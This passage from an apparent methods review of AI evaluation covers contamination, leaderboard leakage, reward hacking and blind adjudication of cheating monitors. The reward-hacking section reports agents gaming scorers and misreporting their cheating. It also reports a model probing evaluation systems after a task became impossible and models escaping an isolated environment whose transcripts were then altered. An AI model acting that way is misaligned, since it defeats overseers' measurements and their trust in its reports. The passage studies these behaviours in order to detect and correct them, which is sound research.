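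Angulo and colleagues also propose a disclosure form in which "unknown" is a valid answer. That option suits hidden tests of commercial models because an outside evaluator usually cannot inspect the training data and would otherwise have to guess or leave the field blank.

### Items written after the model was fixed

A time-split test compares a model's scores on items written before and after its training ended. The model cannot have memorised the newer items, so a sharp drop in its score on them suggests that it had seen some of the older ones. But the newer items may simply be harder. The evaluator can check this by giving both sets to a second model whose training ended before either existed.

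Suppose model A scores 70% on 200 older items and 58% on 200 newer ones, while the older model B scores 52% and 47%. B's 5-point drop cannot come from memorised answers, so it estimates how much harder the new items are. That leaves 7 points of A's 12-point drop unexplained. If the two models disagree on a quarter of the items in each set, the standard error of those 7 points is about 4.8, so they could easily be chance. A time split therefore needs many items to detect moderate contamination.

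Using test items written after a model's training ended depends on knowing that date, which developers report themselves and outsiders usually cannot verify. New items can also draw on old documents or follow a familiar template. Angulo and colleagues suggest a way to check for familiar templates without access to the training data. Before scoring, the evaluator chooses changes that should not affect the ability being tested, such as new names, new numbers or an irrelevant clause, and then reports scores on the original and altered items with uncertainty intervals. A drop in score larger than expected by chance suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model relied on the template.

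### How feedback leaks a hidden set

Each score a developer receives from a hidden test reveals a little about the answers. Take 500 hidden yes-or-no questions and a developer who submits random guesses. A typical submission will be about 1.8 percentage points above or below 50%. When a submission scores below 50%, the developer reverses all its answers, which puts it above 50% by the same amount. Each corrected submission now agrees slightly more often than not with the hidden answers, and a majority vote combines these small advantages. Its expected score is approximately

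Φ(0.80 × √(k/n)),

where k is the number of submissions, n is the number of questions and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After 101 submissions the vote scores about 64%, and after 501 about 79%. On fresh questions it would still score 50%. Picking the best of 100 random submissions, without combining them, would give only about 56%.

An honest team that keeps whatever raised its last score is using the same kind of information as a dishonest team that submits random answers to learn from the scores. The simplest defences are to cap the number of submissions, delay the scores, or give feedback on one part of the hidden set and use the rest only once, for the final ranking.

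Blum and Hardt proposed a more refined defence, the Ladder, in 2015. The leaderboard gives a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by more than a fixed step, and it rounds that score to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. With a previous best of 50% and a step of 5 points, only about one random submission in 80 would get a new score, so the voting strategy would get almost no information from the leaderboard. Real improvements smaller than the step also go unreported, but this matters little if the evaluator sets the step near the smallest difference the test can detect.

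The reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues published in 2015, lets a researcher check many findings against the same hidden data. The researcher works on open training data and submits each finding to a program that holds the hidden set. If the result is about the same on both sets, the program returns only the training figure. If the results differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden figure with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times before the researcher needs new data. The method limits how much the researcher can learn about individual items in the hidden set, but that set must be fairly large, because the noise would otherwise obscure small differences.

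Moritz Hardt, who worked on both methods, now calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He has also studied why benchmarks drove progress despite their faults. One possible reason is that reusing a test set can distort scores more than rankings. In 2019, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure as closely as they could to build a new test set for ImageNet, which researchers had used for years. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, but their ranking hardly changed.

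This result is less reassuring for language models. The classifiers were mostly trained on the same images, whereas each language model developer chooses its own training data, which may include different parts of a test. Angulo and colleagues cite evidence that contamination inflates scores by different amounts in models of different sizes, which can change how the models rank.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

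On Chatbot Arena, the test items are whatever questions visitors ask, so developers cannot memorise them in advance, but they can still select among models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that the site let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points. If two models were level and one gained that many points, it would be expected to win about 64% of the votes between them.

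Luck probably accounts for only a small part of that gain. If ten identical variants each received 1,000 votes, the best would score about 17 points too high on average, so most of a 100-point rise would have to come from real differences between the variants. Singh and colleagues also entered their own variants on the live site and found that submitting several identical or nearly identical models could give an advantage.

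Companies may also learn from private testing what the site's voters like. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reports that Singh and colleagues found the site showed voters proprietary models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. This gave developers of proprietary models more data, and Singh and colleagues argue that the result is overfitting to the Arena instead of better models in general.

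LMArena, which runs the site, rejected the charge of unfairness in 2025, saying that any developer could submit more models, that it had disclosed its testing of unreleased models since March 2024, and that publishing scores for models nobody else could use made no sense. Equal access would resolve the complaint about favouritism, but a developer that tests thirty variants would still have an advantage over one that tests two. LMArena could remove the part of that advantage that comes from luck by scoring the chosen model only on votes cast after its release. It could also publish how many variants each developer tried.

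### Confirming a result on the next model

When a language model labels the data, ordinary preregistration offers weak protection, because the model already exists and researchers can try every prompt on it before registering. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to a model that does not exist yet:

1. Develop the procedure on current models.
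2. Define which future models will be eligible, precisely enough for an outsider to apply the rule to any new release.
3. Register the full procedure and that rule.
4. Run the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

The rule might name certain model families and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. It also has to cover what happens if the new model gives too many unusable answers.

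Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the supposed effect did not exist. In one, a model classified 100 scientific peer reviews as human or AI-written. All the reviews dated from 2020, before AI tools capable of writing them were widely available, so the correct share of AI-written reviews was zero. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change the diets, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time.

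Thomas and colleagues planned 11 configurations for each of 20 models from four companies. The configurations varied the wording, the examples, the randomness of the output and the number of items per prompt, and some nudged the model towards the false conclusion. A result counted as a false effect if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. For each false effect, they checked whether the same configuration also produced one on the next model released.

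They registered the procedure on 25 March 2026, after testing 14 of the models. Grok 4.20 came out six days later and became the confirmatory model. Five later releases were exploratory follow-ups. The registered test used the false effects on GPT 5.4, the last model released before registration, as its cases. Those effects also count towards the totals for each task.

| | Reviews | Diets | Registered test |
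|---|---|---|---|
| False effects on one model | 23 | 44 | 7 |
| Did not carry over to the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) | 6 (86%) |
| Expected if the two models' results were unrelated | 88% | 76% | 78% |

The last row is based on how often any configuration produced a false effect. In the diet task, 44 of the 184 usable results reached 53%. If results on successive models were unrelated, 76% of the false effects would therefore disappear on the next model. Thomas and colleagues found that 73% disappeared (95% confidence interval 58% to 84%).

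### Noise in the false effects

There may have been little in the diet task to carry over. A model that chose a day by flipping a coin would pick the second day at least 53 times out of 100 in about 31% of runs. The second day really was lower in 49 of the 100 sampled pairs, so even a model that judged each pair correctly 80% of the time would reach 53 by chance in about 22% of runs, close to the 24% that Thomas and colleagues observed.

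They chose 53% to detect a shift of about three points, but with 100 items the standard error can be as large as five points. A conventional one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%. Only two of the 184 results were that high, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whereas coin flips would have produced about eight. One configuration, which included worked examples, shows slight signs of a real bias, reaching 53% on 8 of the 17 models that gave usable answers. Overall, though, the diet results look more like chance findings that disappeared when measured again than evidence of prompts that fooled one model and failed on the next.

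The review task gives better evidence of real effects. Six of the 23 false effects carried over, about twice as many as expected if the models were unrelated, although the numbers are small. Some were also too large to dismiss as noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called none of the reviews AI-written when it read them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when it read ten at once. None of the five newest models called as many as 3% of the reviews AI-written in any configuration, so some false effects probably disappeared because newer models made fewer mistakes.

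The registered test adds little, because about five or six of seven false effects would have vanished anyway if the models were unrelated. GPT 5.4 wasn't on the registered list of earlier models because it came out shortly before registration, and Thomas and colleagues added it later. This choice did not make the result look better, since all five of the false effects from the previous model, GPT 5.3 Chat, would have failed to carry over if they had used that model instead.

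The protocol is still useful. It is meant to stop researchers from searching for a favourable result, and such a search works just as well on noise as on a genuine weakness in the model. In the diet task, at least one configuration reached 53% on 15 of the 18 models that gave usable answers, so a researcher free to search would have found a false effect on those 15. A researcher who had committed to a configuration that worked on the previous model would have found the effect again only 27% of the time. That rate is still far too high, so researchers also need to set a threshold above the noise.

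A researcher could try to game the protocol by registering the configuration that had produced the strongest false effect, or the one that had worked most often. With either strategy, at least 60% of the false effects still failed to carry over to the next model. When Thomas and colleagues considered each company's models separately, at least 50% failed. They also resampled the diaries to create real effects of known size. Measuring with the next model detected these effects about as often as measuring again with the same model, so the protocol did not seem to hide real effects.

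Waiting for a newer model without committing to a procedure would not help, because the researcher could search again for a configuration that produces a false effect. Four of the six models released after registration had at least one such configuration. Researchers could also register many configurations privately and reveal only the successful one, which is a problem for any form of private registration. The protocol also assumes that researchers cannot use the next model before its release, but its developer's staff and some outside testers can.

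A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have had a median wait of only about ten days. The protocol suits claims that should hold for more than one model, such as "language models can detect AI-written reviews". For a claim about one existing model, the evaluator needs new test items instead.

### Systems that exploit the scorer

A tested system with access to tools can pass a task without doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to try this on eight well-known agent benchmarks. According to Buntz, the agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. The researchers designed it to exploit the scoring, so the results show how high a system could score without solving tasks, but not how often ordinary models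 cheat.

Estimates of the cheating rate vary greatly with the test and with what the evaluator counts as cheating. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan compared models on 25 scenarios. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (Fakti.bg) gives the highest rates, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If all scenarios count equally, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would have a rate of 4%. A single scenario could therefore explain the gap between the best models, but not the gap between them and the worst.

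*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models on another test. Both tests create opportunities to cheat, so neither measures what share of passes in an ordinary evaluation are false. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, looked for false passes in past evaluation records at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Models had passed by cheating in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of the records, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. Even a low rate matters when evaluators compare models with similar scores, and 4.8% is larger than many gaps on leaderboards.

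Models try to cheat more often than they succeed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all five sometimes tried to cheat. The share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes these rates as lower bounds, because the automated monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often.

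Hamin and Edelman separate solution contamination, in which the system finds the answer during the test, from grader gaming, in which it gets credit for work that does not do what the task intended. Cutting off the internet can prevent a system from looking up answers. In an earlier test that CAISI's *Background* describes, blocking a website that hosts many benchmarks reduced models' performance by about 15%. Grader gaming needs a different remedy, because cutting off the internet does not fix a scorer that accepts bad work.

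The evaluator should first confirm that every task has a valid solution and that the scorer rejects empty or deliberately wrong answers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) notes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck, which makes impossible tasks a particular risk. At AISI, a configuration error made a task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to reach the evaluation's own systems that it set off a security alert.

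Telling the system not to cheat makes the rules clear but does not show that it obeyed them. Asking it afterwards is also unreliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. The evaluator therefore needs to examine what the system did. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting reward hacking in programming tasks. A language model reviewing the work caught the clear cases well, and extra hidden tests added very little.

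Transcripts can also be unreliable. In July 2026, models under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment and into outside systems, and an independent investigation found that the transcripts had been altered. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the boundary around the test separately, because the records of a system that has crossed it may no longer be reliable.

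### Counting exploited passes

When reviewers find that a system passed a task by cheating, the evaluator has to decide how to treat that pass. Suppose agents A and B each attempt 100 tasks. A solves 52 properly and passes another 10 by exploiting the scorer. B solves 55 properly, including 2 of the 10 tasks on which A cheated.

| Rule for A's exploited passes | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
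| Count them as failures | 52.0% | 55.0% | B |
| Drop those attempts for A only | 57.8% | 55.0% | A |
| Drop those tasks for both | 57.8% | 58.9% | B |
| Count them as successes | 62.0% | 55.0% | A |

On 100 tasks, none of these gaps would be statistically significant, but an evaluator could still put either agent at the top of a leaderboard by choosing the rule after seeing the transcripts.

The choice had a far larger effect when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding the attempts that involved cheating raised it to 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, well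 beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

The standard rule existed before the test, so METR could not have picked a headline figure to suit a conclusion about the model. It also published the alternative figures, so readers could see how much the result depended on the rule.

Each way of scoring passes obtained by cheating biases the results differently. Counting them as failures may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding them removes the tasks on which cheating was common, which are often the hardest, and left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures the ability to score points by any means, including cheating.

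The main rule for scoring exploited passes should depend on the evaluation's purpose. A company that wants to know how much work an agent will complete properly should count them as failures. But an evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous ability cannot treat the resulting low score as reassuring, because the model may have exploited tasks it could have solved honestly. The evaluator would have to repair the tasks and run them again, or treat the result as inconclusive.

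The plan also needs to define cheating. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it defeats what the evaluator meant to measure, even if the model broke no explicit rule. That definition makes sense for judging a score, but it gives the evaluator a lot of discretion unless the intention is written down. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a rubric with named categories for each benchmark, examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for unforeseen methods. An evaluator can register such a rubric along with the main counting rule, the results to report under other counting rules, and the rate of exploited passes above which the evaluation supports no conclusion.

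Reviewers should examine failed runs as well as passes and apply the same checks to every system. Otherwise, a system that attracted more suspicion would lose more of its passes. If reviewers find a loophole partway through, the evaluator should fix it, rerun the affected tasks for all systems and amend the plan.

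## Adjudicating disagreements without seeing the tool's output

Sometimes a reviewer concludes that an agent cheated, but the automated monitor did not flag the run. Someone then has to adjudicate the case, and the evaluator will use the resulting reference label when measuring the monitor's accuracy.

To keep the monitor's output from influencing those labels, the adjudicators should work blind. A full procedure has seven steps:

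1. **Fix the rubric.** Write down what counts as each label, which evidence to consult and how to treat borderline cases. Let the adjudicators practise on cases from outside the study.
2. **Strip the file.** Remove the tool's labels, scores and explanations, the names of models and conditions, and everyone else's labels. Give each case a random number, and leave the key with someone who isn't labelling.
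3. **Mix in agreed cases.** Add randomly chosen cases on which the tool and the original annotators agreed, both positive and negative, so that a case's presence in the file reveals nothing about it.
4. **Shuffle.** Give each adjudicator the cases in a different random order.
5. **Label independently.** Have at least two people label every case without consulting each other, and let them answer "cannot judge".
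6. **Settle splits by a fixed rule.** For example, a third person, equally blind, might label every case on which the first two differ.
7. **Lock, then reveal.** Save the labels and publish a hash of the file before anyone opens the key. Record any later change of mind separately.

Blinding cannot settle a disagreement that comes from two definitions of success. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope when a tool silently returns a wrong value. A language model judged whether each agent had completed its task, and six people from a university checked 100 of its verdicts. The people judged whether the final answer solved the user's task, while the model was also told to require evidence for every important claim. The human majority accepted 89 of the answers and the model accepted 69. In 22 of the 24 disagreements, the people accepted an answer that the model had rejected.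 A shared rubric might have prevented many of these disagreements.

The evaluator also has to hide the tool's output without hiding the evidence. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, studied software that can hide a model's attempts to use tools. They counted the hidden attempts with a text-matching classifier and had a person check 98 outputs without seeing the classifier's labels. The annotator's file cut every output off at 2,400 characters, so the annotator could not have found one attempt that began at character 2,585. A second annotator later read the full texts. The two agreed on 61 of the 62 outputs both had seen in identical form, but disagreed on 11 of the other 35. Wang and Sang attribute most of the first annotator's errors to reading habits, such as stopping after a block of code, so the cut-off explains only part of the disagreement.

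Mixing in more agreed cases hides the disputed ones better. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mixed 27 disputed cases with 100 agreed ones when it compared two ways of grading AI agents, so only about one case in five was in dispute. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared a cheap automatic judge called JEV with GPT-6. Its adjudicator labelled 163 cases that at least one of the judges had got wrong according to the benchmark, and 20 others. An adjudicator who knew this design could have assumed that every case was one of the 163 and been right 89% of the time.

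Without a "cannot judge" option, adjudicators have to guess on unclear cases, where a stray hint is likely to have the most influence. On one benchmark of difficult questions, Li and colleagues' adjudicator reached no decision on 11 of the 69 items where the two judges disagreed. The evaluator should report such cases separately and not award them to either side.

When adjudicators disagree, the tool must not get a vote on the final label. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), two people settled disagreements between benchmark labels and the labels given by two language models. If the two people still disagreed after discussion, the final label came from a vote among five labels: their own two, the benchmark's and the two models'. The models could therefore help decide whether their own answers were correct.

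### What each kind of blinding prevents

| Hidden from adjudicators | What could happen otherwise | How it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's output | They drift towards it, or away from it if they distrust the tool | Highlighted passages, file names, cases sorted by score |
| Other people's labels | They copy one another, which makes the labels look more reliable than they are | Shared spreadsheets, comments |
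| The model or condition | They favour the system they expect or want to win | A model's name or recognisable style in the text |
| Whether the case is disputed | They search harder for mistakes than they would in an ordinary case | Too few agreed cases, disputed cases listed first |
| The benchmark's existing label | They defer to it, or go looking for errors in it | A public dataset that they already know |

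Hiding a column does not guarantee that nobody can work out what it contained. Once the labels are locked, the evaluator can ask the adjudicators to guess the tool's output for each case, with "don't know" as an option. Clinical researchers use the same test to see whether patients or assessors have worked out who received the real treatment. An index by Bang, Ni and Davis (2004) summarises the answers:

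(correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know".

The evaluator calculates the index separately for the cases the tool flagged and those it did not. Chance would produce an index of 0, and an index of 1 means that every guess was right. With 100 correct guesses, 60 wrong ones and 40 "don't know" answers, the index is 0.2.

A positive index can occur without a leak, because a careful adjudicator and a good tool will often reach the same label, so someone who guesses that the tool agreed with them will often be right. A better test compares how often the adjudicators' guesses match the tool's output with how often their own labels match it. If their labels match in 85% of cases and their guesses in 86%, the guesses add almost no information. If the guesses match in 97%, something in the file probably gave the output away. Clinical trials have a similar problem, because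 patients who recover tend to guess that they had the real treatment. The request for tests of blinding was dropped in 2010 from CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting trials.

Before anyone starts labelling, the evaluator can also check whether the case file reveals the tool's output. A colleague tries to predict the output from features that should carry no information about it, such as case numbers, order and formatting. If the predictions are better than chance, the evaluator rebuilds the file.

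### Evidence that a visible answer changes the label

Some of the most direct evidence on blinding comes from clinical trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) combined 21 such trials, covering 4,391 patients. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%). In a companion review of outcomes measured on scales, such as severity ratings, Hróbjartsson et al. (2013) found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 68% (14% to 230%).

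In the 2012 review, this bias came from misjudging only a few patients. The same could happen in an AI evaluation. Suppose blinded raters pass 50 of model B's 100 runs and 40 of model A's 100. Raters who know which model is which, and hope that B will win, pass three more of B's runs and three fewer of A's. They agree with the blinded raters on 97% of the 200 runs, but B's lead grows from 10 points to 16.

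*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard et al., 2020), however, found no average difference in estimated effects between trials with blinded assessors and trials without them. The study compared separate trials, which can differ in many other ways, so it is a less direct test than having a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients. Still, it is a reason not to apply the 36% figure to other settings.

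*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 people. Some labelled texts on their own, while others first saw a language model's suggestions. The suggestions did not make the work faster, but people tended to adopt them, which changed the distribution of labels. Language models also appeared more accurate when scored against the assisted labels. An evaluator who asks people to review a model's labels could therefore overestimate how good the model is.

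Expertise only partly protects people from being swayed by a tool's output. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms shown with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

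Zhang and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 agent runs. The software locked their answers before showing them the automatic labels and the reasons for them. The majority's blind answer on whether the agent had completed its task matched the automatic label in 76 runs. After seeing the label, people endorsed it in 252 of 300 individual judgements, or 84%.

The 8-point gap between 76% and 84% does not measure the effect of the reveal, because the 76% counts majorities and the 84% counts individuals. All three people gave the same blind answer on 80 of the runs, so between 208 and 248 of the 300 individual blind judgements (69% to 83%) must have matched the automatic label. The reveal therefore raised agreement by 1 to 15 points. Some of that rise may be legitimate, because the reasons also explained the model's stricter standard. Zhang and colleagues treat the blind answers as their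 main evidence. To measure the effect properly, they would have to report how many individual blind disagreements turned into agreement.

A large gap between two sets of labels can have causes other than blinding. In Yin's study of models that should refuse to act on unsupported claims, one model served as a placebo. It was trained in nearly the same way as the main model, but with the example answers shuffled among the questions. An automatic judge marked 56.2% of the placebo's responses correct. In two rating sessions, language models that did not know which model had written each response marked only 5.0% correct.

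The judge and the masking changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The automatic judge had also supplied the reward during training, and the placebo may have learned to produce responses that it scores highly. The two sessions agreed on all 160 responses in the main test, but Yin did not record which models rated them, so both may have used the same one. The gap is a good reason to distrust the automatic judge. To measure the effect of masking, Yin would need the same raters to score the same responses with and without the labels.

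### Comparing recent designs

Five studies from 2026 differed in which cases they chose for adjudication and what they concealed.

| Study | Cases adjudicated or checked | Hidden from the people labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 27 disputed and 100 agreed | Both graders' outputs, and which cases were in dispute |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 drawn from all models and conditions | The automatic labels, until the blind answers were locked |
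| Wang and Sang, final round | The 15 of 98 on which two annotators and the classifier were not unanimous | The classifier's and both annotators' labels |
| Li and colleagues | 163 that at least one judge got wrong, and 20 others | The benchmark's labels and both judges' outputs |
| Atasoy and colleagues | 141 disputed | Only the other adjudicator's first labels |

Atasoy and colleagues checked news summaries for hallucinations, meaning claims the original article did not support. When a benchmark's label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all agree, two of the researchers decided the case after seeing the label and both models' reasons. On a set of 235 summaries, the new labels raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. On a second set, the gains were 2.3 and 3.8 points, but the researchers adjudicated only 100 of the 242 conflicts and assumed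 the rest would have similar results.

The benchmark's labels may well contain errors, but the adjudicators did not see equal evidence for each side. They saw only a label from the benchmark, but each model's output included an explanation and quoted any passage marked as unsupported. Across both sets, at least one model quoted such a passage in 101 of the 141 disputed cases, and the adjudicators found a hallucination in 94 of those 101. In the other 40 cases, only the benchmark's label indicated a hallucination, and the adjudicators agreed with it in 13. This could be because the models were good at finding real errors, or because quoted passages are persuasive. Atasoy and colleagues suggest that the explanations and quotations may have influenced the decisions. A group that labelled the same cases without seeing the models' output could have shown how large that influence was.

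Blind adjudication can also expose bad benchmark labels, as Li and colleagues found. On HaluEval, which tests whether answers fit the supplied evidence, two judges, JEV and GPT-6, were both marked wrong on the same 26 answers. An adjudicator who could not see the benchmark's labels or the judges' outputs found that the evidence did not support the label in 24 of the 26 cases.

The new labels improved both judges' scores and reversed their ranking. On the 240 HaluEval answers in the audited set, JEV made 30 errors and GPT-6 made 32 under the benchmark's labels. After adjudication, JEV had 10 errors and GPT-6 had 4, so JEV went from leading by 0.8 percentage points to trailing by 2.5. However, one team member made most of the decisions, so it is unclear how often a second adjudicator would have agreed.

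Wang and Sang first adjudicated only the 13 cases on which the annotator and the classifier disagreed. They reviewed just the passage that the classifier had matched and changed 10 labels, all in the classifier's favour. This raised the classifier's precision (the share of its positive labels that were correct) from 28 of 40 to 38 of 40.

When an evaluator reviews only disagreements with the tool, agreement can go up but not down. Before the review, the annotator and the classifier agreed on 85 of the 98 outputs. Deciding the 13 disputed cases by coin toss would have raised that to 91.5 on average. Showing the matched passage also revealed the classifier's evidence.

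Wang and Sang noticed the problem and started again. A second annotator, blind to the classifier and to the first annotator's labels, read all 98 outputs in full. Wang and Sang had already decided that a third person, also blind, would settle every case on which the two annotators and the classifier were not unanimous. That person decided against the classifier in 6 of the 15 such cases. Nobody re-examined the 83 unanimous cases. The final precision was 36 of 40. With the second annotator's labels alone it would have been 39 of 40, which shows how much a single rater can matter in a sample this small.

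Ye and colleagues blinded their labellers more thoroughly. They compared a "hybrid" grader, which checks logs and the final state of the agent's working environment, with a language model judging without those checks. In all 27 disputed cases, only the hybrid grader had reported a problem. Two doctoral students labelled these and the 100 cases on which the graders agreed, using the full evidence but without knowing which grader had flagged what or which cases were in dispute.

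The students' final labels agreed with the hybrid grader in all 12 safety cases. In the 15 cases about recovering from errors, they agreed with it in 13 and with the plain judge in one. The remaining case is unexplained, since one of two opposite yes-or-no labels must be right. The safety result convincingly favors the hybrid grader but is imprecise, because 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%. The comparison shows only that the hybrid grader's extra reports were mostly correct, not how many problems both graders missed.

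### Why agreed cases need checking too

Suppose 200 of 1,000 transcripts violate some rule. An automated tool catches 160 of them and wrongly flags 80 others. Human annotators catch 170 and wrongly flag 40. The tool and the annotators have 25 missed violations and 4 false alarms in common.

| Who flagged the transcript | Transcripts | Actual violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and annotators | 159 | 155 |
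| Tool only | 81 | 5 |
| Annotators only | 51 | 15 |
| Neither | 709 | 25 |

The tool and the annotators disagree on 132 transcripts. If blind adjudicators label all 132 perfectly and the evaluator accepts the agreed labels as correct, the evaluator will count 179 violations. These are the 159 transcripts that the tool and the annotators both flagged, plus 20 of the disputed ones. The tool flagged 164 of the 179, so its sensitivity, the share of violations it catches, appears to be 92%. The true figure is 160/200, or 80%.

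Although the adjudicators made no mistakes, the estimate is wrong because of the cases where the tool and the annotators agreed. The 25 violations that both missed are never counted as violations, and the 4 false alarms they shared count as successes. In this example, the evaluator would have come closer to the truth by skipping adjudication, since taking the annotators' original labels as correct gives a sensitivity of 159/210, or 76%. After adjudication, the share of harmless transcripts that the tool correctly leaves unflagged is 90.7%, close to the true 90.0%, so an evaluator who looked only at that figure would not notice the error.

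Most of the distortion arises because the tool and the annotators tend to miss the same violations, partly because subtle violations are hard for both to detect. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 6 of the 200 (200 × 0.20 × 0.15), and the same procedure would give a sensitivity of 83%.

Unblinded annotation creates more agreed errors. When an annotator adopts the tool's mistake, a case that should have been disputed goes undisputed, and an adjudicator who sees only disagreements will never review it. Blinding therefore has to start with the original annotators, because blinding only the adjudicators comes too late to recover those cases.

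### Sampling the agreed cases

Labeling a random sample of the agreed cases exposes errors that both sides made. Suppose the adjudicators also label 200 of the 709 transcripts that nobody flagged and 80 of the 159 that both sides flagged. They find 7 violations in the first sample and 78 in the second, about as many as expected from the true numbers. To estimate the total number of violations in each group, the evaluator multiplies the sample's count by the size of the group divided by the size of the sample.

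| Who flagged the transcript | Transcripts | Adjudicated | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and annotators | 159 | 80 | 78 | 1.99 | 155.0 |
| Tool only | 81 | 81 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Annotators only | 51 | 51 | 15 | 1 | 15.0 |
| Neither | 709 | 200 | 7 | 3.55 | 24.8 |

The estimated total is 199.8 violations. The tool flagged 155.0 + 5.0 = 160.0 of them, so its estimated sensitivity is 80.1%.

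The estimate depends heavily on those 7 violations. Finding 7 in 200 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 7%, which puts the tool's sensitivity between roughly 71% and 86%. That range is wide but excludes the misleading figure of 92%. Even a sample with no violations would not have confirmed 92%, because zero in 200 is still compatible with a rate of about 1.5%, which would mean about 11 missed violations among the 709 and a sensitivity of 86%.

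If the tool gives a score as well as a label, the evaluator can make better use of the adjudicators' time by oversampling transcripts that the tool nearly flagged. Weighting corrects for the oversampling as long as every transcript had a known, nonzero chance of selection. Without weights, the results describe only the sample. Wang and Sang deliberately included many near-misses among their 98 outputs and found that the classifier made four false alarms and two misses. They do not treat the difference between these counts as an estimate of the classifier's net error over all outputs.

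The two graders in the study by Ye and colleagues may also have missed some of the same problems. When students reviewed cases on which the graders agreed, they rejected 3 of the 50 problems both had reported and found problems in 2 of the 50 cases both had passed. If the 50 passed cases had been a random sample of 1,000 such cases, they would imply about 40 problems that both graders missed, more than the 27 in dispute. However, Ye and colleagues chose the agreed cases as a matched set and used them only to check the procedure, so the weights do not apply here.

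### Discrepant analysis in medical testing

Medical laboratories ran into the same problem in the 1990s, when they compared new DNA-based tests for chlamydia with the older method of growing the bacteria in culture. Culture misses some infections, so a sample that was positive only on the new test might be a false alarm or a real infection. Laboratories often retested just the samples on which the two methods disagreed and accepted the rest as correct, a procedure that became known as discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution.

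Hadgu (1996) argued in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that the procedure is biased in favour of the new test. Some laboratories retested only samples that were positive on the new test and negative in culture. Retesting these samples can reclassify an apparent false positive as a true positive, but it can't find infections that the new test missed. The retest often relied on DNA as well, so it could make the same mistakes as the new test. An evaluator who asks one language model to adjudicate the output of a closely related one takes a similar risk.

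Laboratories retested some samples because comparing a new test with a flawed older one is also misleading, but the US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests advises against reporting results altered by discrepant resolution. The reweighting in the transcript example follows the same logic as Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction for a related problem, in which only some patients receive the definitive test.

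### Errors that fall on one condition

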